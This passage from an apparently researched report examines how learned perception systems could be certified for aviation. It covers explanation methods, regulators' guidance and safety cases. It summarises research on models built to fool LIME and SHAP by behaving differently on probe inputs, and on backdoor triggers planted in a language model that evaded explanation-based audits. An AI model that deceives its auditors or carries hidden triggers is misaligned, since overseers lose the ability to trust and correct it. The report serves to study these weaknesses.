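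A manufacturer could build a model to deceive explanation methods. LIME and SHAP both query a model with altered inputs that look unlike real data. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Dylan Slack and colleagues exploited this with a program that used one classifier for real inputs and a harmless one for inputs that looked altered. On criminal records, its decisions on real inputs depended on race alone, but LIME reported an irrelevant feature as the most important. The program also deceived SHAP, though less completely. An honest developer's network can have a milder form of this problem if it behaves differently on tiles with grey patches.

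### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves, from four premises, a limit on what integrated gradients and SHAP can reveal.

1. The method is complete, so the features' shares add up to the difference between the output for this input and the average output for the baseline.
2. The method is linear. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each share depends only on that feature's own function.
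3. The user wants to know how the output changes when one feature moves within a small range around its present value, and the baseline includes values just outside that range.
4. The family of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with simple straight-line pieces outside it. Moderately large ReLU networks can do this.

Suppose models A and B each have one input, the brightness of a patch, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image. Both models output 0 at brightness 0 and 0.5 at brightness 1, but at brightness 1 A's output is rising and B's is falling. A complete method must give brightness a share of 0.5 in both models, so the share does not show whether a slightly brighter patch would raise or lower the output. The proof generalises this construction by showing that, for any behaviour near the image and any share, some model in the family has both.

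It follows that no rule based on the share can beat guessing in the worst case:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule has a 90% chance of recognising each model that depends on a feature, it must also have at least a 90% chance of wrongly flagging some model that does not.

The theorem covers the worst case, which training might rarely produce. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether explanation methods could identify if raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME, which the theorem does not cover, sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but no method did on images. However, the image experiments treated each pixel as a feature, and a developer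 is more likely to ask about a whole object, such as a lake.

Despite this result, all the methods work on linear models, and gradients are reliable for small enough changes. Developers can also query the model directly. If the output never changes faster than the input, the paper's formula gives five random queries a 92% chance of revealing that a 5% change in one pixel can move the output by 1%. Testing ten pixels together takes about 20,000 queries, and testing 20, the size of a distant aircraft, would take about 200 million. Direct testing is therefore practical only when developers have a specific change in mind, such as replacing the water.

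### Looking for a shortcut nobody knows about

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts in training data. For example, in a set of hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, they pasted a hospital tag onto every image of the youngest group. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other images made the network assign more than 85% of them to that group. Other networks learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background.

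Heat maps highlighted the tag when a network relied on it and the image contained one, but they did not reliably reveal the blur. When the images contained no tag, as can happen when a developer doesn't know what to look for, the maps gave no clear sign that anything was wrong.

False alarms were also common. The team compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the tag. For gradient maps of dog photographs, the similarity was 0.71 when the network relied on the tag and 0.76 when it did not, so a highlighted tag did not prove that the network was using it as a shortcut.

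Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people notice. They trained 100 networks with a planted shortcut and 100 without, then trained a classifier to distinguish the two groups using only their explanations. On simple drawings of shapes, its accuracy on explanations from new networks was 72% to 83% with heat maps and 80% to 89% with influential training examples. It often succeeded even when the image did not contain the planted pattern. But the classifier had learned from networks with the same shortcut, and a developer looking for an unknown shortcut has no such networks to train it on.

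### Whether explanations help people catch errors

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). In half of the conditions, they warned participants about possible shortcuts. The table gives the median answers. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image.

| Explanation shown | Sound network, no warning | Shortcut network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Shortcut network, warning |
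|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept test (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

People rejected the faulty network only if they had been warned and saw a concept test. Without a warning, heat maps and concept tests lowered the median score from 4 to 3, which would not be low enough to stop a faulty product.

Other studies also found limited benefits. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found that 54 participants judged whether models were defective mainly from the predictions, even when they had heat maps. Giang Nguyen and colleagues found in 2021 that heat maps helped people no more than similar training images did. The clearest success is the husky experiment from the paper that introduced LIME. Before seeing explanations, 10 of 27 students trusted the faulty classifier and 12 mentioned snow as a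 possible cause. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The snow was easy to see and to recognise as irrelevant, unlike a slight blur.

Study design may also make explanations look more useful than they are. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a common set-up in which people choose between two models with similar scores, one of which is faulty. People given that task are already looking for a difference, whereas a pilot in cruise is not.

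Explanations can also lead people to trust a model more than they should. Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani found that misleading explanations could persuade domain experts to deploy a racially biased model. A heat map beside each aircraft on the cockpit display could have a similar effect if it looked equally convincing for correct and false detections.

### Interpretable models or explanations added afterwards

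In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), Cynthia Rudin argues that a completely faithful explanation would be the same as the model, so nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matches the model on 90% of inputs, users cannot rely on it for the other 10%, and they may not know which inputs those are. Rudin also disputes that interpretable models have to be less accurate than black boxes, especially when the data are tables of meaningful features.

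Defenders of explaining a trained network can reply that the pixels in a camera image are not meaningful features on their own. Nobody has a readable rule for finding a 20-pixel aircraft, and prototype and concept networks still compute their intermediate results with layers that people cannot read. Explanations have also helped people find real faults. DeGrave and colleagues used them to trace a COVID-19 classifier's answers to text markers on X-rays. A simple model also does not guarantee that people will notice mistakes, since Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found that showing people how one worked could make them worse at detecting and correcting its errors.

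Vinuesa and colleagues want explanations to play a part in certification but accept much of the criticism. They warn that explanations added afterwards can create a false sense of understanding, and they call for testing whether such explanations are faithful and stable.

For the aircraft detector, Rudin's argument applies best to the steps after the network. The rule that turns bounding boxes into tracks and the rule that triggers a warning use positions, speeds and times, so developers have little reason to replace them with a network and then explain it.

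Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam question whether explanations should be a condition of trust. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), they argue that a heat map shows which parts of the input influenced a network's output, but doctors must guess which features in those parts mattered, and people tend to guess sensible ones. They would rely on thorough validation in varied settings, much as doctors rely on trials of drugs whose mechanism they only partly understand.

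This argument is persuasive for a doctor assessing one patient or a pilot assessing one detection. It is less persuasive for developers, because validation finds a fault only if it includes the condition that exposes it. Testing at a second hospital may miss a model's reliance on markers if both hospitals use the same ones. An explanation can suggest which hospital or altered image to test next, although in the shortcut experiments explanations worked best when people already suspected the cause. Developers therefore have most to gain from using explanations to form hypotheses, which they then check with validation tests.

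### Whether test results can certify the reasons

*Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) argues formally against relying on validation alone. Suppose an input v is 0 in every test image. Model f ignores v, and model f′ is identical except that it gives v a weight W. The two models produce the same outputs on all the test data, so they have the same accuracy, calibration and conformal coverage. If v becomes 1 in service, f′ may fail. No statistic based on those test results can distinguish the models, but the gradient with respect to v can, because it differs by W.

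The proof is sound, and the situation is realistic, since an attacker may plant a trigger or a rare reflection may be absent from the test images. But the paper's claim that detection requires access to the model's internals holds only if testers limit themselves to data drawn from the test distribution. A tester who sets v to 1 by hand will see the difference in the outputs, but must first think of trying v. Changing each of a tile's 786,432 values in turn would find a trigger that depends on a single value, but not one that needs several at once.

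Some explanations would also miss the fault. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 multiply the gradient by v − 0, which is 0 on every test image, so f and f′ get the same map. Shakhovska and colleagues report a similar failure. They planted a trigger phrase in a language model's training data, and the phrase changed the model's answer in at least 99% of cases once it appeared in a fifth of one class's examples. On clean text, conformal coverage barely changed, and an audit with integrated gradients also missed the trigger.

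In another experiment, they planted a cue in messages from the app Telegram. As the share of affected training messages rose to 80%, the attack's success rate rose from 28% to 88%, while accuracy on matched validation data improved from 0.73 to 0.89. The distance between the model's explanations and those of the original model grew with the attack, from 0.10 to 0.18, but stayed below the 0.20 limit that the same paper uses for an acceptable explanation. Training on only 300 clean messages produced a distance of 0.33, so a stricter limit would also reject models that nobody had attacked.

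Explanation drift is not in itself a safety failure. Suppose developers retrain the aircraft detector, and its heat maps move from the wings to the tail while its outputs stay the same. If the outputs are the same throughout the operational design domain, the pilot is no worse off. But the developers know only that the outputs are the same on the test images. If wings and tail were always visible together in those images, the new network might miss an aircraft whose tail is hidden, so the drift is a good reason to test that case. The old maps are also no longer evidence about the network now in use. If the cockpit display shows the explanation, drift can itself be a safety failure, because a misleading explanation is then a faulty output that a pilot might act on.

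### Reading the network's internals

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computation a network performs. They look for features, which are patterns of internal activity that represent something recognisable, and for circuits, which are the weighted connections through which some features produce others. In the aircraft detector, features for thin lines and for a hub might combine into a feature for a rotor, which raises the helicopter score. Researchers test such an account by intervening on the network, for example by setting the rotor feature to zero. If the helicopter score stays the same, the account is wrong or incomplete.

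Explaining a network is harder if single neurons mix unrelated concepts, as most researchers have believed. They therefore often train an additional network to separate the concepts, and its errors need checking too. Two findings from late 2026 suggest that this mixing is less of a problem than they believed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activity separately. Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026) reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

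These findings are encouraging, but certifying a perception network would require much more evidence. If 90% of 10,000 neurons had one main role, a safety argument would still have to cover the other 1,000, as well as the minor roles of the rest. A label such as "rotor" would have to stay accurate in haze and low sun, and researchers would have to show how the labelled neurons combine to produce or suppress a bounding box. They would also have to repeat the findings, which come from language models, on networks that process images. The 2026 study of a runway-locating network's internal features is a step towards this.

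The method used to interpret a network also needs validating. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes nine checks to run before interpreting a model's neurons with a given set of prompts. Two are pass-or-fail tests of whether the arithmetic or the sampling alone could produce the apparent result. The other seven measure how much the interpretation depends on choices such as the number and length of the prompts. All nine have to be repeated for a new model, so retraining the aircraft detector would presumably mean repeating a similar procedure.

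### What certification experts expected

Fresz and colleagues interviewed 15 experts in early 2024, who disagreed about how much such methods could help a system get approved. Some expected almost no influence, because performance thresholds already exist and explanations of complex systems can't be robust or complete enough. Others, especially those who had found real faults with explanations, wanted them included as one small piece of evidence alongside testing and formal verification. Almost all agreed that explainability can't truly be measured, or at least not without user studies.

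They hoped for progress from concept-based and mechanistic methods but expected formal verification and uncertainty estimates to matter more for certification. Several preferred simple, interpretable models wherever possible, and some considered AI inappropriate for high-risk uses.

Two of the experts pointed out that certifiers normally check whether a manufacturer's evidence meets the standard and assume that the evidence itself is correct, but that a heat map can be wrong even if the manufacturer is honest. Either manufacturers would have to guarantee that their explanations are correct, or certifiers would have to examine how the explanations were produced. Fresz and colleagues consider the first hardly possible with current methods, and the second requires expertise in both the network and the explanation method.

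## What aviation regulators accept

Neither EASA's main guidance on machine learning nor the FAA's roadmap commits the authority to accepting a particular method. The FAA has agreed with one manufacturer on how to show that a small neural network meets the rules. As of early December 2026, neither authority appears to have announced an approval for a neural network on a civil aircraft.

### How far an applicant can rely on a document

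| Kind of document | What an applicant can do with it |
|---|---|
| Research report | Borrow its methods, without knowing whether an authority will accept them |
| Draft guidance | Find out what an authority expects to ask for, which may still change |
| Published standard | Follow it, if the authority has recognised it |
| Means of compliance agreed for one project | Show compliance in the agreed way on that project |
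| Granted approval | Install the equipment and use it |

The MLEAP project's final report, which EASA published, is a research report. DO-178C is a published standard that both authorities recognise, and it still applies to the conventional code around a network. Equipment added to an existing type of aircraft is usually approved through a supplemental type certificate.

### EASA's W-shaped process

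EASA sets out its expectations in a series of concept papers. Issue 2, from March 2024, covers machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. EASA says Issue 2 is not yet definitive or detailed guidance, so this report treats it as a draft. Applicants can still use it, because EASA can refer to it in a certification review item, which records how the agency will handle a novel feature of one project.

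Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. The left arm runs down from the aircraft's requirements to the code, and the right arm runs up from tests of the code to tests of the aircraft. Each level of testing sits opposite the requirements it checks. This scheme has no place for training, so EASA adds a second V for the data and the model, which makes a W. For the aircraft detector, the work would go roughly as follows:

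1. Derive the network's requirements from those of the whole system, including the operational design domain (ODD) and the detection rate.
2. Set quality requirements for the images and labels, collect the images, and check them against those requirements.
3. Train candidate networks and choose one.
4. Test the chosen network on images from step 2 that the developers set aside and did not use to train or choose it.
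5. Convert the network to run on the flight computer.
6. Test the converted network, and then the whole system, against the original requirements.

Developers test the network before and after the conversion because the version used in flight differs slightly from the one they trained. Rounding its weights to 8 bits, for example, could make it miss some faint aircraft that it detected before.

Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the main objectives in a paper for the European Rotorcraft Forum. The paper is undated, but they cite a link timestamped 22 July 2025 and expect EASA's first approvals by the end of that year, so it describes the position in the second half of 2025.

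| Objective | What the applicant has to do |
|---|---|
| DM-07, DM-08 | Define quality requirements for the data, such as completeness and correct labels, and verify that the data meet them |
| LM-02, LM-05 | Choose performance measures and test the model on independent data that reflect the conditions of use |
| LM-03 | Identify the training hardware and software, and qualify them if the applicant claims credit for them |
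| LM-04 | Give quantified bounds on how well the model generalises |
| LM-06 | Document any changes between the trained model and the one that flies, and show that they do not degrade its behaviour |

The two data objectives include most of the checks on coverage and labels described earlier, but they do not specify how much data is enough. The detector's developers would have to propose a minimum number of images of snow with low sun and persuade EASA that it was adequate.

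LM-04 is harder to meet. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect applicants to combine extensive testing with theory, such as measures of a model's complexity. The theoretical bounds for large networks are still far too loose for a safety assessment, so the tests would have to supply nearly all the evidence. As an example of the effort involved, Evans (2025) reports in *Certifying the Future* that Jon Damush, head of the avionics company uAvionix, told an industry panel that Iris Automation had flown more than 17,000 encounters between aircraft to train its detection algorithms. If developers set aside 17,000 independent encounters for testing and their detector missed none, they could claim a miss rate below about 1 in 5,700.

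Robustness means the model keeps meeting its targets when the input changes slightly or conditions are poor. The detector's developers could add sensor noise to test images, darken them or simulate dirt on the lens, and count how many detections disappear. EASA aims for good performance under all foreseeable conditions, so this evidence is incomplete if the developers leave out a foreseeable condition.

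Applicants also have to repeat some of this work when they change the system, because the earlier certification does not carry over automatically. For example, if the manufacturer of the detector replaces the flight computer, it must analyse the effect and work out which objectives to assess again.

The requirements for AI used as a tool on the ground depend on who checks its output. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) proposes that a tool may not need qualification if someone independently verifies everything it produces. By this reasoning, a model that suggests labels for training images might not need qualification if reviewers checked every label. If nobody checked them, the applicant would have to show that the model was reliable enough.

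### Explanations, confidence and monitoring

EASA wants some explanation for any safety-related use of AI, and defines explainability as giving people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" about how a system produces its results. Developers, certifiers and investigators need to trace and justify the model's behaviour, and EASA treats explanation for them as part of AI assurance. Pilots and other users need to interpret an output in time to act on it, and EASA treats explanation for them as part of human factors.

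Bezzecchi and colleagues mention heat maps as one technique an applicant might use. They add that EASA expects additional safety measures to reduce the remaining risk where nobody can gain full insight into a model. This is reasonable given how poorly heat maps did in tests of faithfulness. An applicant who submitted a heat map would still have to show that it was "reliable", and aviation has no agreed test for that.

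The concept paper also asks applicants to design the system so that it indicates the level of confidence in its output, and to monitor whether inputs stay within the ODD. It does not prescribe softmax scores, ensembles, conformal prediction or any other technique. Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors among the methods that authorities and standards bodies are still exploring as means of compliance.

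The operator and manufacturer have to keep monitoring the system after approval. EASA's 2026 paper suggests that authorities ask how an applicant will detect falling performance, drift in the data and unexpected behaviour. EASA also wants systems to record data for this monitoring and for accident investigations. It warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough", and asks whether the person's expected role is realistic in abnormal conditions. The detector's manufacturer would need evidence that a pilot who has relied on the display for an hour will search the sky properly when the display becomes unavailable.

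### Which functions EASA will consider

EASA classifies AI systems by the role people have in their operation. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with one, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. The aircraft detector is at Level 1 because it only shows traffic to the pilot. This classification is separate from the assurance level, so a Level 1 system can have a demanding assurance level if a pilot could not recover from its mistakes.

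At first, EASA will accept learned components only below assurance levels A and B, which cover catastrophic and hazardous failures. The components must also use supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute the exclusion to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. They expect EASA to revisit it as techniques improve.

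An applicant also cannot claim a lower level just because the network is one component of a larger system. If the detector's failure contributes to a major hazard, the network must meet all the requirements of its assigned level.

### From concept papers to European rules

EASA has begun to turn this guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published a notice of proposed amendment, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The proposal responds to the European Union's AI Act. It covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised learning, according to *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*, Avionics and Testing Innovations' copy of the agency's announcement.

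Comments on NPA 2025-07 closed in March 2026. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the agency had not yet published its responses. EASA has said that a second proposal, originally planned for 2026, will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation, such as aircraft certification. Until EASA adopts the rules, NPA 2025-07 is a guide to what they may contain, and an applicant cannot show compliance with it.

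EASA is also revising the concept paper. EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 on 3 June 2026 and asked for comments by 12 August. The draft adds Level 3 systems, reinforcement learning and symbolic AI (systems that reason with explicit rules or knowledge). These additions matter less to the aircraft detector, which uses supervised learning and leaves decisions to a pilot, than to an aircraft that flies without a pilot.

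### The FAA's route

The FAA prefers to learn from individual applications before it writes general rules. Its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI. The agency plans to start with low-risk uses and to apply existing requirements and methods except where they prove inadequate. It also distinguishes "learned" systems, which are frozen after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in use. Bezzecchi and colleagues expect the first approvals to cover only learned systems.

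The FAA states in its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning that assurance cannot rely on traditional design methods. An applicant must still show that equipment performs its intended function without unacceptable hazards, but needs new kinds of evidence in addition to what existing methods provide.

The roadmap cites one earlier use of machine learning, in the collision-avoidance standard ACAS X, whose developers used machine learning to build weighted risk models. This is a weak precedent for the aircraft detector because ACAS X takes its advice from fixed numerical tables, which engineers can examine entry by entry, and does not need to find aircraft in images.

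When existing policy does not cover a new feature, the FAA and the applicant use an issue paper to record the problem and agree on a solution. The applicant gets an answer without waiting for a new rule, but another manufacturer cannot assume that the FAA will accept the same solution for its product.

In meetings with industry, the FAA has also described six characteristics of a trained model. It expects applicants to turn them into requirements and then show that the deployed system meets each one. The examples in the last column are invented.

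| Characteristic | Meaning | Possible requirement for the aircraft detector |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | How closely outputs match the answers in the development data | Finds 99% of labelled aircraft in the training images |
| Behaviour | What the model outputs inside and outside the ODD | Reports no high-confidence boxes when the lens is covered |
| Expected error | A statistical measure of error in prediction | Misses at most 2% of aircraft within 2 km |
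| Level of confidence | A statistical assessment of how good an output is | Of boxes with 90% confidence, 88% to 92% are right |
| Sensitivity | How much the output changes when the input changes | Normal sensor noise moves a box by at most 2 pixels |
| Data completeness | Whether the data cover all valid inputs | At least 300 encounters for each pair of conditions |

Some of these definitions are loose. "Level of confidence" could mean the calibration of each output, as in the example, or the statistical confidence behind a measured error rate. The FAA also calls all outputs inside the ODD "intended behaviour" and all outside it "unintended". If the detector reported a helicopter over an empty lake in good weather, that false report would be intended behaviour under this definition, and the applicant would have to deal with it as part of the expected error.

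The six characteristics do not include an explanation of the model's decisions. But Bezzecchi and colleagues read the roadmap as requiring that people can understand or oversee the system's decisions. That wording would let an applicant rely on oversight by a pilot.

### Collins's Recommended Cruise Level

The clearest public example of an agreed means of compliance covers Recommended Cruise Level, a function Collins Aerospace developed to suggest efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the project, and one of them, Darren Cofer, works for Collins, so their account is partly the company's own.

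Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a function with little potential for harm. The network only makes recommendations, and the pilot decides whether to follow them, so its assurance level is D. At the panel Evans covered, Kyle Ford of Collins said that the function was not a new capability and that the aim was to test the certification process. Collins worked with the FAA for more than a year.

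Collins began by submitting a white paper with three kinds of information:

- **The network and its use.** Collins described the network's architecture, its purpose and the ODD.
- **The data and training.** It described the datasets, how it had collected and curated them, and the training procedure, including the tools and settings.
- **The test results.** It showed that the trained network met its requirements for accuracy and reliability, and the other criteria for the advisory function.

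The FAA and Collins then agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and recorded the agreement in an approved issue paper, project number SP06883WI-Q. The agreement applies to several technical standard orders, the FAA's minimum performance standards for types of equipment. The FAA did not relax its requirements because the network was only one part of the software.

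The FAA therefore considered evidence about the data as well as ordinary tests. The published account mentions no coverage score or method for finding wrong labels, so it is unclear how closely the FAA examined the datasets. It also mentions no uncertainty estimates, runtime monitors or explanations of individual outputs. Collins may have submitted some of these, but nothing in the account suggests that the agreement depended on them.

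This evidence could be enough for Recommended Cruise Level and too little for the aircraft detector, because no program can supply the right answer for every possible camera image. For Recommended Cruise Level, the original algorithm can presumably supply the right answer for any input, so Collins would not need people to label data or flights to collect rare cases. If the network had six inputs and engineers tried 20 values of each, there would be 64 million combinations. If the algorithm took a millisecond for each, a computer could produce every answer in about 18 hours.

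Level D also avoids one of the main technical problems, structural coverage, which DO-178C requires only from level C upwards. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) examines the level D objectives one by one and concludes that a learned system can satisfy them despite the conflicts between machine learning and conventional development. For level C, Dmitriev and colleagues had to add a second, dissimilar network to their runway-sign reader. Both are research studies, and neither led to an approval.

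The issue paper settles how Collins can show compliance, but it is not an approval either. Collins still has to show that the equipment containing the network complies.

### A joint standard, still in draft

The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International are developing a joint standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. They hope it will do for machine learning what DO-178C does for conventional software. The joint committee they formed in 2019 has so far published a report on the problems, in 2021, and a taxonomy of terms, in 2024.

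According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue of the standard will cover only supervised models that do not change in use, up to assurance level C, and will leave out human factors and information security. Like EASA, the committee uses a W-shaped process. It treats the model and the processing of its data as one unit, called the machine learning constituent. For the aircraft detector, this would include the network and probably the code that cuts each camera image into tiles, because an error in that code could make the network's test results meaningless.

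ED-324 is behind schedule. A first SAE ballot ended in April 2025 with about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE opened its own consultation that August. The committee was then aiming to publish in June 2026, but in early December 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. Supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027, so the first applicants may have to use the standard without them.

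Publishing the standard will not be enough to make regulators accept it. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was worried the standard would come too late for its own rules. The FAA objected that it concentrates on how developers build a model and pays too little attention to the finished one. This objection has some force, because two networks from the same well-documented process can behave differently under new conditions, so an assessor also needs evidence about the particular network that will fly. But that evidence is limited to what someone thought to test, and records of the data and training can show an assessor what else to test.

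### PilotEye and the wait for a first approval

PilotEye is the real product most similar to the aircraft detector. Daedalean developed it with the American avionics maker Avidyne to detect traffic in camera images and show it to pilots of light aircraft. According to a company article in Future Transport-News' *Behind the Scenes*, Avidyne applied to the FAA for a supplemental type certificate in December 2021, and EASA was validating the work at the same time. The intended assurance level is C, so PilotEye would be a harder test of the process than Recommended Cruise Level.

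The expected date of approval has moved more than once. *First Cockpit Application of Machine Learning Approaches Certification* (Warwick, undated) reported that Daedalean expected approval by early 2025. On 3 June 2025, AIN (2025) gave the end of 2025 as the new date and reported that the regulators had completed two of their four audits. In conventional software projects, the first two audits cover planning and development, and the third covers verification. The regulators' third audit was due to start in the summer of 2025, according to AOPA's *Daedalean PilotEye*.

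The AOPA article, from October 2025, also states that no safety-critical AI had yet been certified for civil aviation. The latest dated news about Daedalean, from 5 January 2026, is Aerospace Testing International's *Destinus completes $225m acquisition of AI avionics firm Daedalean* (2026). Destinus makes unmanned aircraft and plans to use Daedalean's technology in them, so a certificate for light aircraft may have become less urgent. Neither PilotEye nor any other learned function appears to have been approved since October 2025. An approval could have gone unreported, but the first one would probably have attracted attention.

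Little is public about the evidence for PilotEye. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, said in an interview, *Inside Daedalean's push to certify machine learning avionics for the eVTOL era* (Scerri, 2025), that the company had developed a certification method with both authorities. He described collecting images over different regions, from deserts to mountains, and verifying the network on a separate dataset before freezing it. He also stressed that the system is deterministic, so it always gives the same output for the same input. This makes tests repeatable, but it does not show that the network will be right about untested images. He did not mention uncertainty estimates or explanations, although the confidential certification documents may cover both.

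### Status in December 2026

| Item | Kind of document | Position |
|---|---|---|
| MLEAP report, level D study, runway-sign study | Research report | Published |
| EASA Concept Paper Issue 2 | Draft guidance | Available for use on individual projects |
| EASA Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance | Comments closed in August 2026 |
| NPA 2025-07 | Draft guidance, in the form of proposed rules | Responses to comments still awaited in September 2026 |
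| FAA roadmap | A plan, closest to draft guidance | Published, but prescribes no detailed method |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft of a future standard | Publication planned for 31 December 2026 |
| DO-178C | Published standard | Recognised for conventional software |
| Recommended Cruise Level | Means of compliance agreed for one project | Issue paper approved |
| PilotEye | Application for an approval | No approval announced |

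The next table compares the methods with this record. Its last column covers only public information, so it leaves out whatever EASA and the FAA have agreed for PilotEye.

| Method | Role in guidance | Acceptance so far |
|---|---|---|
| Defined operating conditions | Expected by both authorities | Part of the evidence for Recommended Cruise Level |
| Checks on the dataset | EASA objectives DM-07 and DM-08; FAA data completeness | Description of the data accepted for Recommended Cruise Level; no specific measure named |
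| Tests on independent data | EASA objectives LM-02 and LM-05; FAA expected error | Test results accepted for Recommended Cruise Level |
| Generalisation bounds | EASA objective LM-04 | None known |
| Robustness tests | Expected by EASA; FAA sensitivity | None named for Recommended Cruise Level |
| Uncertainty estimates | Indication of confidence for EASA; FAA level of confidence | None named for Recommended Cruise Level |
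| Runtime monitors | Monitoring expected by EASA; methods still under study | None known |
| Explanations | Expected by EASA for developers and users; not among the FAA's six characteristics | None named for Recommended Cruise Level |
| Two dissimilar networks | Established technique for conventional systems | Research only |

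## Safety arguments and approvals in cars, medical devices and railways

Aviation authorities give applicants a list of objectives to meet. In some other industries, developers have to write their own argument that a system is safe, called a safety case. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) uses a common definition of a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment.

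The idea of a safety case comes from Britain, where a committee concluded in the 1970s that fixed lists of safety measures encouraged companies to comply without thinking and soon went out of date. Safety cases later spread to offshore oil, railways, cars and some American medical devices, according to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016).

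### From evidence to a claim about a hazard

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is material such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

For the aircraft detector, the hazard is a missed aircraft with no warning to the pilot. The safety case's main claim could be that this happens in at most 1 in 1,000 encounters inside the operational design domain (ODD), the limit used earlier to set uncertainty requirements. That limit holds if the detector misses at most 2% of aircraft and a monitor catches at least 95% of the misses, so the safety case has to support both figures and the assumptions behind them.

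| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The test encounters resemble those in service | Counts for each pair of conditions; separate flights for training and testing | A condition nobody listed |
| The detector misses at most 2% of aircraft | Results on the test encounters | Aircraft that the annotators missed too |
| The monitor catches at least 95% of the misses | Share of missed aircraft that triggered a warning | Too few misses to measure the share |
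| Detections depend on the aircraft, not the background | Error rates after replacing water with farmland | A shortcut nobody thought to test |

The 2% and the 95% are valid only if the test encounters resemble those in service. If the test flights included no snow, neither figure applies to flights over snow. Explanations have a smaller role because they suggest what to test but are not themselves the evidence. If a heat map highlights water, that is a reason to replace the water and use the result of a new test as evidence.

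### AMLAS and the SMIRK pedestrian detector

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, builds this kind of argument for a single learned component. It has six stages and produces 34 items of evidence and documentation. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues published what they believe is the first complete application of AMLAS by a team that did not include its inventors.

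SMIRK is an emergency braking system for a simulated car. When the radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. A second network, called an autoencoder, compresses and reconstructs the part of the image around the detection. If the reconstruction is poor, the object is probably unlike the training data, and the system does not brake. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

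1. **Scope.** The team identified two hazards, which were missing a pedestrian and braking for something else ("ghost braking"). A driver can brake for a pedestrian that SMIRK misses, but has no chance to counteract ghost braking.
2. **Safety requirements.** They turned the hazards into measurable limits, such as missing at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. Reviewers from the partner organisations formally inspected the requirements.
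3. **Data.** They wrote 20 requirements on the relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy of the data. The simulator then produced 4,928 scenarios with eight human figures and 100 with shapes such as cones. The training, internal test and verification sets each used different figures.
4. **Training.** They trained the detector, chose a confidence threshold, and checked the result on 139,526 internal test images.
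5. **Verification.** Engineers who had not helped to develop the model tested it on 208,884 images of new figures: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker.
6. **Deployment.** The team ran the whole system in 38 simulated scenarios. It braked in all 25 that had a pedestrian, although in two of them the car still hit the pedestrian. It never braked for a shape.

The verification results show how much the argument depends on the autoencoder.

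| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

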